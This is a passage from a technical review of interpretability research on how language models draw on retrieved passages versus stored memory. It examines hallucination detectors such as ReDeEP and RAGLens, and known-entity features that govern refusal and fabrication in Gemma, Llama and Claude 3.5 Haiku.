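AttriWiki removes the contradiction but introduces another regularity. Its context examples all concern names the model failed to recall, while its memory examples all concern names it could recall. A probe could therefore learn to tell unfamiliar names from familiar ones without detecting where the answer came from. The SQuAD test has the same problem, because Brink and colleagues first removed the questions the model could answer without the passage. *Context or Knowledge* (2026), which asks models to report the source of their own answers, considers the similar possibility that a model's report depends on whether the answer fits its stored knowledge rather than on how the model produced it.

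This problem is hard to fix through dataset design. Separating familiarity from source would require context-derived answers about familiar names, which AttriWiki leaves out because the model could also have recalled them.

A second regularity is that the answer appears in the passage in every context example and in no memory example. The text-only classifiers could not use this because they saw the passage but not the answer. With both, they could have labeled nearly every example correctly by searching the passage for the answer. The probe might rely on a similar search. When the probe reads the hidden state, the model has already produced the first token of the answer, and the model's attention heads can look for an earlier occurrence of that token.

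Brink and colleagues ran two further tests with questions from SQuAD. In the first, they paired facts the model knew with randomly chosen passages. In the second, they used decoy passages, which were also unrelated to the question but contained the correct answer word for word. If the answer to a question about the Forth Bridge is 1890, a decoy passage might mention a painter born in 1890.

The table compares the linear probe's results in each test with what three simple shortcuts would predict. It assumes that the model could answer the decoy questions from memory too, which would make "memory" the expected label.

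| Test | If it detected a passage | If it searched for the answer | If it detected familiarity | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact, right passage | Context | Context | Context | Context, 92% to over 99% |
| Known fact, random passage | Context | Memory | Memory | Memory, 92% |
| Known fact, decoy passage | Context | Context | Memory | Memory, 72% |

The random passages show that the probe doesn't label an answer context-derived just because a passage is present. That was the least likely shortcut, since every AttriWiki example contains a passage and the probe could not have learned it. A probe using either of the other two shortcuts would produce the same 92% result as one that detects the source, so this test can't distinguish between them.

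The decoy test is more informative. Brink and colleagues report it only for Llama, where the linear probe had an accuracy of 0.724 and the small neural network 0.541. The linear probe can't have relied entirely on finding the answer in the passage, or it would have classified nearly all these answers as context-derived. The neural network seems to have relied on this more heavily, even though it did slightly better on AttriWiki. A more flexible probe can evidently gain a point on familiar data by learning a rule that fails on other data.

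Chance, or 0.5, is a questionable baseline for the 0.724 that Brink and colleagues describe as well above chance, because if every answer should count as recalled, a probe that always gave that label would score 1. A more useful comparison is with the random passages, where the probe classified 92% of answers as memory. That share fell to 72% when the unrelated passage also contained the answer. Either the passage led the probe to misclassify some recalled answers or the model copied some answers from it, and the label can't show which.

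Familiarity could explain both results, but it can't fully explain the probe's behavior. In a separate test, where the model knew the fact and the passage answered the question, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as context-derived, whereas a detector of familiarity alone would have classified them as recalled. These prompts also resemble the decoy prompts in all three respects in the table: a passage is present, it contains the answer, and the model knows the fact. The main difference is whether the passage is relevant to the question. The probe therefore seems to detect either the answer's source or the passage's relevance, perhaps mixed with familiarity. Relevance usually accompanies copying, as it did in Farahani and colleagues' steering experiments, and these tests don't separate the two.

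### Errors and the apparent source

The finding that answers from the wrong source are more often wrong depends on the same probe. Brink and colleagues compared error rates according to whether the probe's label matched the source that the model should have used. Their measure was relative risk:

RR = (error rate when the label didn't match) / (error rate when it did).

The increases of up to about 70% and about 30% therefore correspond to relative risks of 1.7 and 1.3, not to percentage-point increases. If 20% of the answers with a matching label were wrong, a relative risk of 1.7 would mean that 34% of the other answers were wrong.

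The larger figure, a relative risk of 1.7, raises a doubt about the probe. It comes from known facts paired with random passages, where an answer copied from the passage should almost always be wrong. If every answer the probe classified as copied was wrong, then about 59% of those it classified as recalled were wrong too, a remarkably high rate for facts the model had just shown it could recall. If fewer of the recalled answers were wrong, some of the answers classified as copied were correct, and the model had most likely recalled them. The scoring may have inflated both error rates, since it sometimes rejected correct answers. For example, when a question asked whether some houses were bigger or smaller, it rejected "smaller" because the expected answer was "smaller houses".

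The association is still useful as a warning sign. Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two yes-or-no properties are related, gave a p-value far below 0.001. But the experiment can't show that using the wrong source caused the errors. A confusing question might produce both a wrong answer and a hidden state that is hard for the probe to classify.

### No class for fabrication

Both designs sort every answer into context or memory. Tighidet and colleagues had a third label, "not defined", for answers that matched neither the planted object nor the stored one, but they discarded those examples before training. In one discarded example, the prompt stated that the writer Lisa Appignanesi is a citizen of Finland. Llama3-8B had previously given the UK, but now answered "France". This could be a fabrication or a weaker association that the false statement made the most likely answer. *Which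 Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), a study of steering in knowledge conflicts, keeps such answers in its totals and has separate labels for responses containing both candidate answers and responses containing neither. These labels record only which words appeared, so they don't identify fabrication.

A two-way probe has no label for fabrication, so it must classify a fabricated answer as either copied or recalled. Suppose the prompt has no passage and the model, with no opening date stored for the Forth Bridge, answers "1902". Nothing in the probe's training pushes p towards 0.5 when neither label fits. The value of p depends only on how far the hidden state lies along the direction w, which separates copied answers from recalled ones. A fabricated answer could lie anywhere along w, including far towards one end, where the probe would classify it with high confidence.

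The label given to "1902" would depend on what the probe has learned. A probe that mainly detects familiarity would tend to classify it as context-derived, even though this prompt contains no date to copy, because unfamiliar names always had that label in training. A probe that mainly checks whether the answer appears in the prompt would classify it as memory, which would also be misleading because someone might then try to correct a stored fact that doesn't exist.

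Brink and colleagues' error analysis may already include some fabrications. In one half of it, the model had the right passage but had failed to recall the fact in the study's own test, and the probe still classified some answers as coming from memory. The model may have known the fact after all, the probe may have been wrong, or the model may have ignored the passage and made something up. The probe's two labels can't distinguish these cases. They also can't separate false answers that rely on the model's associations with the subject from those that don't, a distinction that *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) draws.

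AttriWiki's pipeline could supply examples for a third class. When the model fails to recall a name, GPT-4o-mini could remove that name from the passage, as it already does for known names. Researchers could then keep the examples in which the model gives another name that isn't in the passage. Some of these would be false recall, so the labels would need further checking. But unfamiliar names would then appear both with and without an answer to copy, so a probe could no longer do well by treating every unfamiliar name as a sign that the answer came from the context.

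## Can context use and memory use be scored component by component?

A trained probe may pick up familiarity or relevance instead of the source of an answer. Researchers can instead decide in advance what to measure. If attention heads bring in text from the prompt and feed-forward layers add stored knowledge, researchers can try to calculate how much each contributes to a word. This approach began with *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a detector for hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where an answer contradicts or goes beyond an accurate, relevant retrieved passage.

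### One score for the passage and one for memory

The External Context Score (ECS) gives each attention head a number for each token of the response. It takes the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gives the most weight and averages their hidden states from the model's final layer. It then compares this average, e, with the final-layer state x_n of the current token:

e = (1/|I|) Σ x_j, summed over the tokens j in I,

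ECS = (e · x_n) / (‖e‖ ‖x_n‖),

where I is the set of selected passage tokens. This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score means that the current token's state resembles the states of the passage words to which the head attended most.

The Parametric Knowledge Score (PKS) gives each feed-forward layer a number for each token. It reads the hidden state just before and just after the layer with the logit lens, the technique that gave Geva and colleagues their word lists. This produces two probability distributions over the vocabulary, p before the layer and q after it. The PKS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

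PKS = ½ Σ p_i ln(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i / m_i), with m_i = (p_i + q_i) / 2.

The score is 0 if the layer leaves the distribution unchanged and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two distributions have no words in common.

As an invented example, suppose the vocabulary contains only "1890" and "1964", and a feed-forward layer changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8. Both values of m are then 0.5, and each of the two sums is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.193, so the PKS is also about 0.193. If the layer had only raised the probability of "1890" from 0.8 to 0.9, the PKS would have been about 0.010.

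### What separates truthful responses from hallucinated ones

Sun and colleagues first calculated both scores for Llama-2-7B-chat on the training split of RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinations in models' responses. The tasks were answering questions, summarizing news and turning structured data into text. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average ECS on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The PKS was higher on hallucinated responses, especially in the later layers. The heads with the largest difference in ECS tended to be copying heads, though the correlation was moderate (0.41).

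The results for the 1,006 heads agree, but they are not independent, because every head's score for a token uses the same final-layer states. The head only determines which tenth of the passage goes into the average. If a token's state resembles the passage as a whole, it will probably resemble most of those averages. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, later found that the ECS varied little from layer to layer in the examples they plotted. They took this as a sign that attention to the passage is spread across the network, but the formula could produce much the same pattern by itself.

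To test whether these components affect the output, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers. Separately, they multiplied the output of the five feed-forward layers most closely related to hallucination by ten. Both changes affected the probability of truthful responses significantly more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers. The components therefore matter for producing truthful responses, but the experiment didn't test the scores assigned to them, so it can't confirm that the PKS measures how much a layer recalls.

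When context scores were low, the model had usually still attended to a relevant part of the passage. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases that Sun and colleagues checked, the most-attended part of the passage was relevant to the error, according to GPT-4o. They conclude that the model usually loses the information after attending to it. Attention weights alone wouldn't reveal this failure, so the ECS also uses the state of the generated token.

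### Detection and the share of each score

The detector adds up the PKS of selected feed-forward layers, F, and subtracts the ECS of selected heads, A:

H = α Σ PKS_ℓ − β Σ ECS_(ℓ,h), for ℓ in F and (ℓ,h) in A.

A higher H means a hallucination is more likely. One version works token by token. The other divides the passage and the response into chunks, pairs them using attention, and measures each pair's similarity with BGE, a separate model that turns text into vectors. The ECS in the chunk version mostly compares two texts, so it is close to what Worledge and colleagues call corroboration.

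The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth. The single-score columns use the token version, and the last column gives the best of the other detectors Sun and colleagues tested.

| Model | PKS alone | ECS alone | Both, by token | Both, by chunk | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |

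The best detector other than ReDeEP was RAGAS for Llama-2-7B and a probe on hidden states for the other two models. RAGAS splits a response into short claims and has GPT-4o-mini check each one against the passage. ReDeEP led by 2 to 4 points on RAGTruth, and its chunk version led by 3 to 12 points on Dolly, a second dataset with accurate passages.

Most of the token version's performance on RAGTruth comes from the ECS. Adding the PKS raised AUROC by only 1 to 2 points in the token version, but by 4 to 10 in the chunk version. Sun and colleagues tuned the number of feed-forward layers in the PKS separately for each model, and the token version used 10 in Llama-2-7B, 17 in Llama-2-13B and 30 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B. With nearly every layer included, as in Llama-3-8B, the score can hardly be isolating a particular place where the model recalls facts.

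### What the scores actually measure

Sun and colleagues call the two scores "intuitive proxies" and acknowledge that they may not be exact. The PKS measures how much a layer changes the predicted words, but not why or in which direction. If the layer in the invented example had moved the model from "1964" to "1890", the score would still have been 0.193, even if "1890" was in the passage and "1964" was the false memory. A feed-forward layer can also change the prediction without retrieving any fact, by processing what the attention heads have just brought in from the passage.

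The PKS can miss recall as well. It covers only tokens in the response, so it leaves out the information that early feed-forward layers gather at a subject named in the question. It also doesn't count the attention heads' later extraction of that information. A model could recall "1890" this way while its feed-forward layers barely changed the prediction.

The ECS has a similar problem, because a state can resemble the passage even when the model didn't copy from it. If the passage says the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and the model could also recall that year from training, the state for "1890" will probably resemble the states of the passage words whether the model copied the year or recalled it. A model that misreads the passage and answers "1882" might also get a high score, since that year is in the passage too.

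Sun and colleagues selected truthful responses to questions that the model could also answer without the passage, and found that the PKS was lower on these than on hallucinated responses. They conclude that the model relied less on its memory for the truthful responses. But its memory agreed with the passage in these cases, so the PKS could also be low because the feed-forward layers had little to change.

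### Correct, false and irrelevant passages

Liu and colleagues tested how the scores respond when the passage changes. They took 6,557 questions from TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and paired each with three passages. The correct passage contained the answer. The incorrect one was the same text after a language model had replaced the answer with a false one, and the irrelevant one came from a different question. They then averaged both scores over the whole response and combined them as

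Ψ = ECS − λ · PKS,

with λ chosen to make the two scores equally large on average. A higher Ψ should mean that the model relied more on the passage.

Averaged over four models, Ψ was higher for the correct passage than for the incorrect one in 79.2% of comparisons, and higher than for the irrelevant one in 84.3%. When Liu and colleagues instead asked the models to state their confidence, it was higher for the correct passage in only about 20% of comparisons with incorrect passages and 66% to 79% of comparisons with irrelevant ones. The Ψ scores therefore contain information about passage quality that the models' stated confidence does not.

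The result for incorrect passages is a problem if Ψ is supposed to measure the source of an answer, because copying a false answer uses the passage as much as copying a true one and should produce a similar score. Some difference is expected, since models sometimes ignored the false passage and answered from memory. Llama 3 8B answered 36% of the questions correctly despite the false passage. If all of those answers came from memory and had a lower Ψ than the answer with the correct passage, and the remaining comparisons split evenly, Ψ would favour the correct passage about 68% of the time. The actual figure was 85.5%.

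Wrong answers that came from neither source could explain part of the gap. Otherwise, Ψ seems to depend on both whether the model uses the passage and whether the passage agrees with the model's memory.

Liu and colleagues also tested the PKS without any passage, where an answer can only be recalled or fabricated. Classifiers trained on the PKS from every layer predicted whether TriviaQA answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, their AUROC was 0.54 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. MMLU also tests stored knowledge, so a general measure of recall should have worked there too. Liu and colleagues suggest the score may be useful only for open-ended answers, not single letters. Even on TriviaQA, classifiers that used simpler logit-lens features, such as the rank of the chosen word at each layer, did better, at 0.75 to 0.85.

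### Replacing the scores with uncertainty

Wang (2025), in *SEReDeEP*, keeps ReDeEP's division between heads and feed-forward layers but replaces both scores with estimates of semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy directly, a researcher samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and computes

SE = − Σ p(C) ln p(C),

where p(C) is the probability of group C. If every sampled answer says 1890, the entropy is 0. If half say 1890 and half say 1902, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. Wang trained probes to estimate this number from a single hidden state. The new memory score is the change in estimated entropy across a feed-forward layer, and the new context score compares the current token's estimated entropy with that of the attended passage tokens.

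The reported accuracy of Wang's method differed from ReDeEP's by −1.2 to +2.8 percentage points across two datasets and three models with about 7 billion weights each, less than the 3% to 10% improvement Wang claims. On RAGTruth with Llama 3, its AUROC was 0.7824, practically the same as ReDeEP's 0.7829.

The change also makes the scores less informative about an answer's source, because a model can be equally certain of an answer it copies and one it recalls. As evidence that the scores measure reliance on memory, Wang reports that switching off eight randomly chosen feed-forward layers lowered the hallucination score. But that score measures the change a layer makes, so it would tend to fall anyway when layers are switched off and make no change.

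### Learning the signal from thousands of features

RAGLens, the detector that Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) present in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, doesn't assume which component does what. It runs an SAE on one layer of the model and records the highest strength that each latent reaches anywhere in the response. It then keeps the 1,000 latents that carry the most information about the hallucination labels and fits a separate curve to each:

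g(P) = b + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Here P is the probability of a hallucination, g converts it to a scale on which the effects add up, b is a constant, z₁ is the recorded strength of the first latent and f₁ is its curve.

The table gives AUROC. The third column contains the best result among all the other detectors that Xiong and colleagues list.

| Dataset and model | ReDeEP | Best other than RAGLens | RAGLens |
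|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.746 (ReDeEP) | 0.841 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.850 (a probe on attention heads) | 0.896 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.795 | 0.795 (ReDeEP) | 0.876 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.842 | 0.842 (ReDeEP) | 0.857 |

The gains range from 1.5 to almost 10 points. Sun and colleagues had reported 0.805 for the attention-head probe on the 13B model, below ReDeEP. ReDeEP's lead on that model therefore seems to depend on how researchers run the probe.

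The SAE itself may contribute little to the gains. When Xiong and colleagues replaced its latents with raw hidden states and kept the rest of the method, performance was about the same if they used many dimensions. The SAE did better when they kept only a few, because it concentrates the useful information in fewer dimensions. ReDeEP also used labels to choose its components, but RAGLens fits 1,000 curves, which gives it much more flexibility to fit the labels.

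The latents do show what the detector responds to. One in Llama-3.1-8B fires before unsupported numbers and dates, for example after "at the age of" when the passage gives no age. Xiong and colleagues expected this latent to influence the output, and in their example the model continued with "25" when it was set to 0 but wrote "an unspecified age" when it was set to a large positive value. Strengthening a latent associated with hallucination thus made the answer more faithful. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the latent represents a warning that a detail is probably unsupported, although the evidence comes from a few examples.

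A latent like this seems closer to measuring fabrication than either of ReDeEP's scores, but the labels only mark whether the passage supports the response. If the passage omits someone's age, a correctly recalled age and an invented one are both unsupported, so the labels don't separate recall from fabrication.

### Scoring text that another model wrote

Xiong and colleagues also applied RAGLens to AggreFact, a collection of summaries by older models such as BART and T5. With Llama-2-7B reading the summaries, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.833. Llama-2-7B hadn't written any of them, so its hidden states couldn't show whether their content came from memory or from copying. The detector must have relied on something else, most likely how well each summary matched its document. It may also rely on this match when a model reads its own answers.

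ReDeEP's memory score (PKS) may depend more on which model wrote the text. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces a benchmark with long passages and tests ReDeEP on responses from other models. Its results suggest that the PKS from a 13B Llama model is less informative there. This would make sense if the PKS partly reflected how a model produced its own words, though the benchmark's passages and questions also differ from RAGTruth's. ReDeEP also has to store the full attention matrices, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory they take up.

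Detectors of this kind depend heavily on having a passage to compare with. *RAGognizer* (2026), which adds a trained detection component to the language model, reports an AUROC of 0.94 on questions where the passage contradicts the model's memory. Without a passage, the AUROC fell to 0.69, which was still the second best of the detectors tested.

### Wrong citations in newer models

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) tested ReDeEP's two scores, ECS and PKS, on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and the detector had to find citations to documents that didn't support the claim. Classifiers using both scores had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 for the smaller model and 0.54 to 0.61 for the larger one. Perplexity alone reached 0.64 for the smaller model and 0.67 for the larger one, where it did better than the classifiers.

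Dassen and colleagues blame this partly on the logit lens, which they consider an unreliable way to read intermediate states. They also object that the ECS covers the whole prompt, including the instructions, but Sun and colleagues' formula selects tokens only from the retrieved passage. Correcting the logit lens might not help much. Liu and colleagues found that one corrected version, the tuned lens, was no better than the logit lens at predicting whether answers were correct, though they didn't test it in the PKS.

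Dassen and colleagues measured feed-forward activity by the length of the update, ‖x_after − x_before‖, and combined it with three other scores, including the cosine similarity between the attention and feed-forward updates. The combination reached 0.68 to 0.74 across both models. Correct citations had longer feed-forward updates than wrong ones, which seems to contradict ReDeEP's finding that strong feed-forward activity accompanies hallucination. But the two papers measure different things, since a long update can leave the predicted words almost unchanged. The data also covered only 301 citations for the smaller model and 572 for the larger one.

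The citations provide a clear case of feed-forward activity without recall of the word being scored. Dassen and colleagues measured activity at the digit in markers such as "[Source: 1]". The numbering is specific to the prompt, so the weights can't store which document is number 1. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers use stored knowledge to check the claim. Even if that is right, the model had to get the digit from the prompt.

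## What do known-entity features detect, and how do they lead to fabrication?

Detectors such as ReDeEP compare an answer with a retrieved passage, so they are of little use when the prompt contains only a question. Whether the model then recalls an answer or fabricates one should depend on whether its weights store information about the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of that information at the subject's name, where recall begins. They found SAE latents that fire mainly on names the model can answer questions about, and others that fire mainly on names it can't.

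### Finding the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. They discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

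This rule classifies whole entities rather than individual facts. A film's attributes were its director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration and cast, so a film could count as known even if the model got four of the six wrong. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could guess some attributes without knowing the entity.

They then ran SAEs on the hidden state at the last token of each name, layer by layer. For each latent, let f_known be the fraction of known entities on which it fires and f_unknown the fraction of unknown ones. Its separation scores are

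s_known = f_known − f_unknown and s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known.

Suppose a latent fires on 320 of 400 known films and 30 of 300 unknown ones. Then f_known is 0.8, f_unknown is 0.1 and s_known is 0.7. A latent that fires on 80% of each group scores 0.

To find latents that weren't specific to one type of entity, Ferrando and colleagues calculated each latent's score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and used the lowest of the four. A latent that scores 0.7 on films but 0.2 on cities therefore ranks below one that scores 0.4 on every type. They excluded latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens in ordinary text, then selected the best remaining latent for known entities and the best for unknown ones.

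Separation of known from unknown entities improved through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four entity types were also in the middle layers. The unknown-entity latent fired on the made-up names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (as a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (as a Beatles song), while the known-entity latent fired on the real ones. "20 Angry Men" contains only common words, so the unknown-entity latent apparently responds to the whole name and not just to unusual words.

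### Familiar or merely predictable

As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They also repeated the search in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different developer. The table shows how often each model's latents fired on the new songs.

| Model | Unknown-entity latent fired | Known-entity latent fired |
|---|---|---|
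| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity latent failed to activate on almost half of the songs, so a lack of activation is poor evidence that a model knows the subject. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data in other contexts.

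Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested the two Gemma 2 2B latents on 800 of the original entities that had not been used to select the latents. The known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an average AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent with 0.745. Both scores are well above chance, but neither latent can classify every name correctly.

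A well-known name is also easier to predict. After "12 Angry", the next word is very likely to be "Men", so a latent might fire because that word was predictable, whether or not the model had stored anything about the film. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a latent's activity and the probability the model gave the token. They conclude that predictability alone can't explain the latents' activity.

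These correlations are less reassuring than they look, because a latent that fires on very few tokens can't correlate strongly with something that varies across all of them. If we treat the latent as simply on or off, the correlation is

r = D √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires. D is the average probability of those tokens minus the average for all others, in standard deviations. Gemma 2 2B's known-entity latent fired on 0.6% of tokens, so a correlation of 0.067 implies a D of about 0.87, which is a large difference. For Llama's known-entity latent, the same calculation gives only about 0.07. Predictability may therefore explain part of what the latent detects in Gemma, but it probably explains little in Llama.

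### Steering towards refusal

The SAEs came from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which only continues text. Ferrando and colleagues used the SAEs' latents to steer the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. To steer with a latent, they added its direction d, scaled by α, to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. They counted an answer as a refusal if it matched one of a list of common phrases, such as one about having no access to real-time information.

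On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. It could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents in the same layer at the same strength.

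The asymmetry may arise partly because refusals had little room to fall. When Che and Li repeated the experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, the unsteered model declined only 33% of them, and steering with the unknown-entity latent raised this to 79%. But two of Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that lack of room isn't the whole explanation. Removing the unknown-entity direction from Gemma's weights reduced refusals considerably, so there was room for a larger fall. Llama 3.1 8B often refused without steering, yet steering with its known-entity latent didn't reduce refusals. The two latents therefore don't seem to have equal and opposite effects on refusal.

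To remove the direction, Ferrando and colleagues changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream, replacing each row w with

w′ = w − (w·d)d,

where d has length 1. No component could then add anything along d. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction than the effect of a large push, although the direction may also carry information other than familiarity.

The push was very large, with α between 400 and 550, or about twice the length of the hidden state. If d were at right angles to the original state, the steered state would have a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with d and 0.45 with the original. Stronger steering didn't always lead to more refusal. Asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model invented "Berlin, Germany". With steering, it declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500 it described him as a professional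 soccer player.

### Attention to the name

Geva and colleagues found that attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from the subject's hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar process in Gemma 2. For "Kawhi Leonard", one head promoted words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". The extraction heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, so an unfamiliar name may affect recall as well as refusal.

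To test for a causal link, Ferrando and colleagues added each latent's direction at the end of the name. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced later heads' attention to the name, even when the entity was known, and adding the known-entity latent increased it. They compared each latent with ten random ones and counted how many times the difference was statistically significant.

| Model | Known-entity latent raised attention more | Unknown-entity latent lowered attention more |
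|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked one in that model passed 9 of 10 comparisons, so the result depends on which latent is chosen. Attention shows only how strongly a head reads from the name. If the state at the name contains no opening year, more attention can't produce a correct one, but it may bring over related information that makes an invented year more plausible.

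The latents had a smaller effect when the model was asked directly whether it knew an entity. Gemma 2 2B favored "yes" when asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity, even if the entity was unknown. Steering with the unknown-entity latent weakened the preference for "yes" on known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent slightly strengthened it on unknown ones. A model's hidden state can evidently separate familiar from unfamiliar names better than its answers do.

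### Uncertainty about an answer

Ferrando and colleagues also looked separately for latents that predict whether an answer will be wrong. They used Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model with 18 layers, and left out questions it refused to answer. They read the hidden state at the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the whole question, rather than at the name. They ranked latents by a t-statistic, which is the difference between a latent's average strength on correct and wrong answers, divided by the standard error of that difference.

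The best latent, in layer 13, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732 and an F1 score of 0.72. The F1 score is modest, because a detector that labelled every answer wrong would score 0.67 if half the answers were wrong. In ordinary text, the latent fired on statements about missing information, for example that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

This latent is more likely than the entity latents to reflect which fact the user wants, because it comes after the whole question. It still can't identify the source of an answer, because a model might be uncertain about a true but weakly stored fact, and the labels mark only whether answers are right or wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found latents with a similar separation in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They left basketball players out of the smaller model's test because that model refused almost every question about them.

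### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how familiarity affects refusal in a larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, that uses 30 million sparse features to reproduce what the model's feed-forward layers compute. An SAE breaks down a single hidden state, while this network can also be used to estimate how one feature affects another. They used these estimates to build an attribution graph for a given prompt, showing which features contributed to the output.

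When the model ran as a plain text predictor, it completed a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays with "Pickleball". When asked about his sport in an assistant chat, it apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. The graph for this refusal contained sport-related features that favoured naming a sport, but a group that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" features outweighed them.

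Features that fire on almost any chat prompt directly activated the "can't answer" features, so refusal seems to be the default, and the model answers only if something suppresses it. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the refusal, and they also seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, which were weaker or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the features directly:

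| Prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes responds with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan | Strengthen features for unfamiliar names | Not enough to cause a refusal |

The Batkin result is a direct example of how familiarity features can lead to fabrication. Strengthening these features removed the model's refusal but gave it no information about Batkin's sport, so it made one up.

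The last row of the table is the reverse of what happened in Gemma 2 2B, where the unknown-entity latent had a strong effect and the known-entity latent had a weak one. The methods and intervention strengths differ, so the reversal may not reflect a real difference between the models. In Claude, the Jordan features may also have kept suppressing refusal while the experimenters strengthened the features for unfamiliar names.

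Lindsey and colleagues report that they had to intervene on features at strengths much higher than their original values and that some results were unexpected, so they think they have found only part of the mechanism. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those. Their graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so the graphs can't show whether a familiar name changes attention as it does in Gemma.

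### A familiar name and an invented authorship

The same circuit can fail without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

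In the Batson prompt, none of the "known answer" features identified in the Jordan prompt were active. When Lindsey and colleagues switched them on, the model stopped declining to answer and invented a paper. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than in the Jordan prompt. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline to answer.

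This suggests that the model recognized Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal, but couldn't reliably recall a paper by him. Its answer still reflected some knowledge of him, since he and the paper it named are both associated with deep learning. The experiment didn't test whether the weights linked him to that particular paper, so it can't show whether the answer was a fabrication or false recall.

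Such answers may be common. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of language models' wrong answers named a more popular entity than the correct one, and 20% to 40% named an entity that appears with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer does. For example, a model that doesn't know a film's director may name a more famous director.

### Knowing a name without knowing the fact

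*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between familiarity and correct answers more systematically, using four Polish models from the Bielik family with 1.5 to 11 billion weights. The main test covered 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Each prompt asked in Polish who the person was, and Brzezinka read the models' internal states before the answer began.

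The table gives the AUROC of linear probes that separated famous athletes from invented ones. The other columns count the famous athletes for whom another language model judged all five sampled answers correct. The strict judge could also mark an answer wrong for being cut off, while the lenient judge checked only the key facts.

| Model | Familiarity probe | All answers correct, strict judge | All answers correct, lenient judge |
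|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
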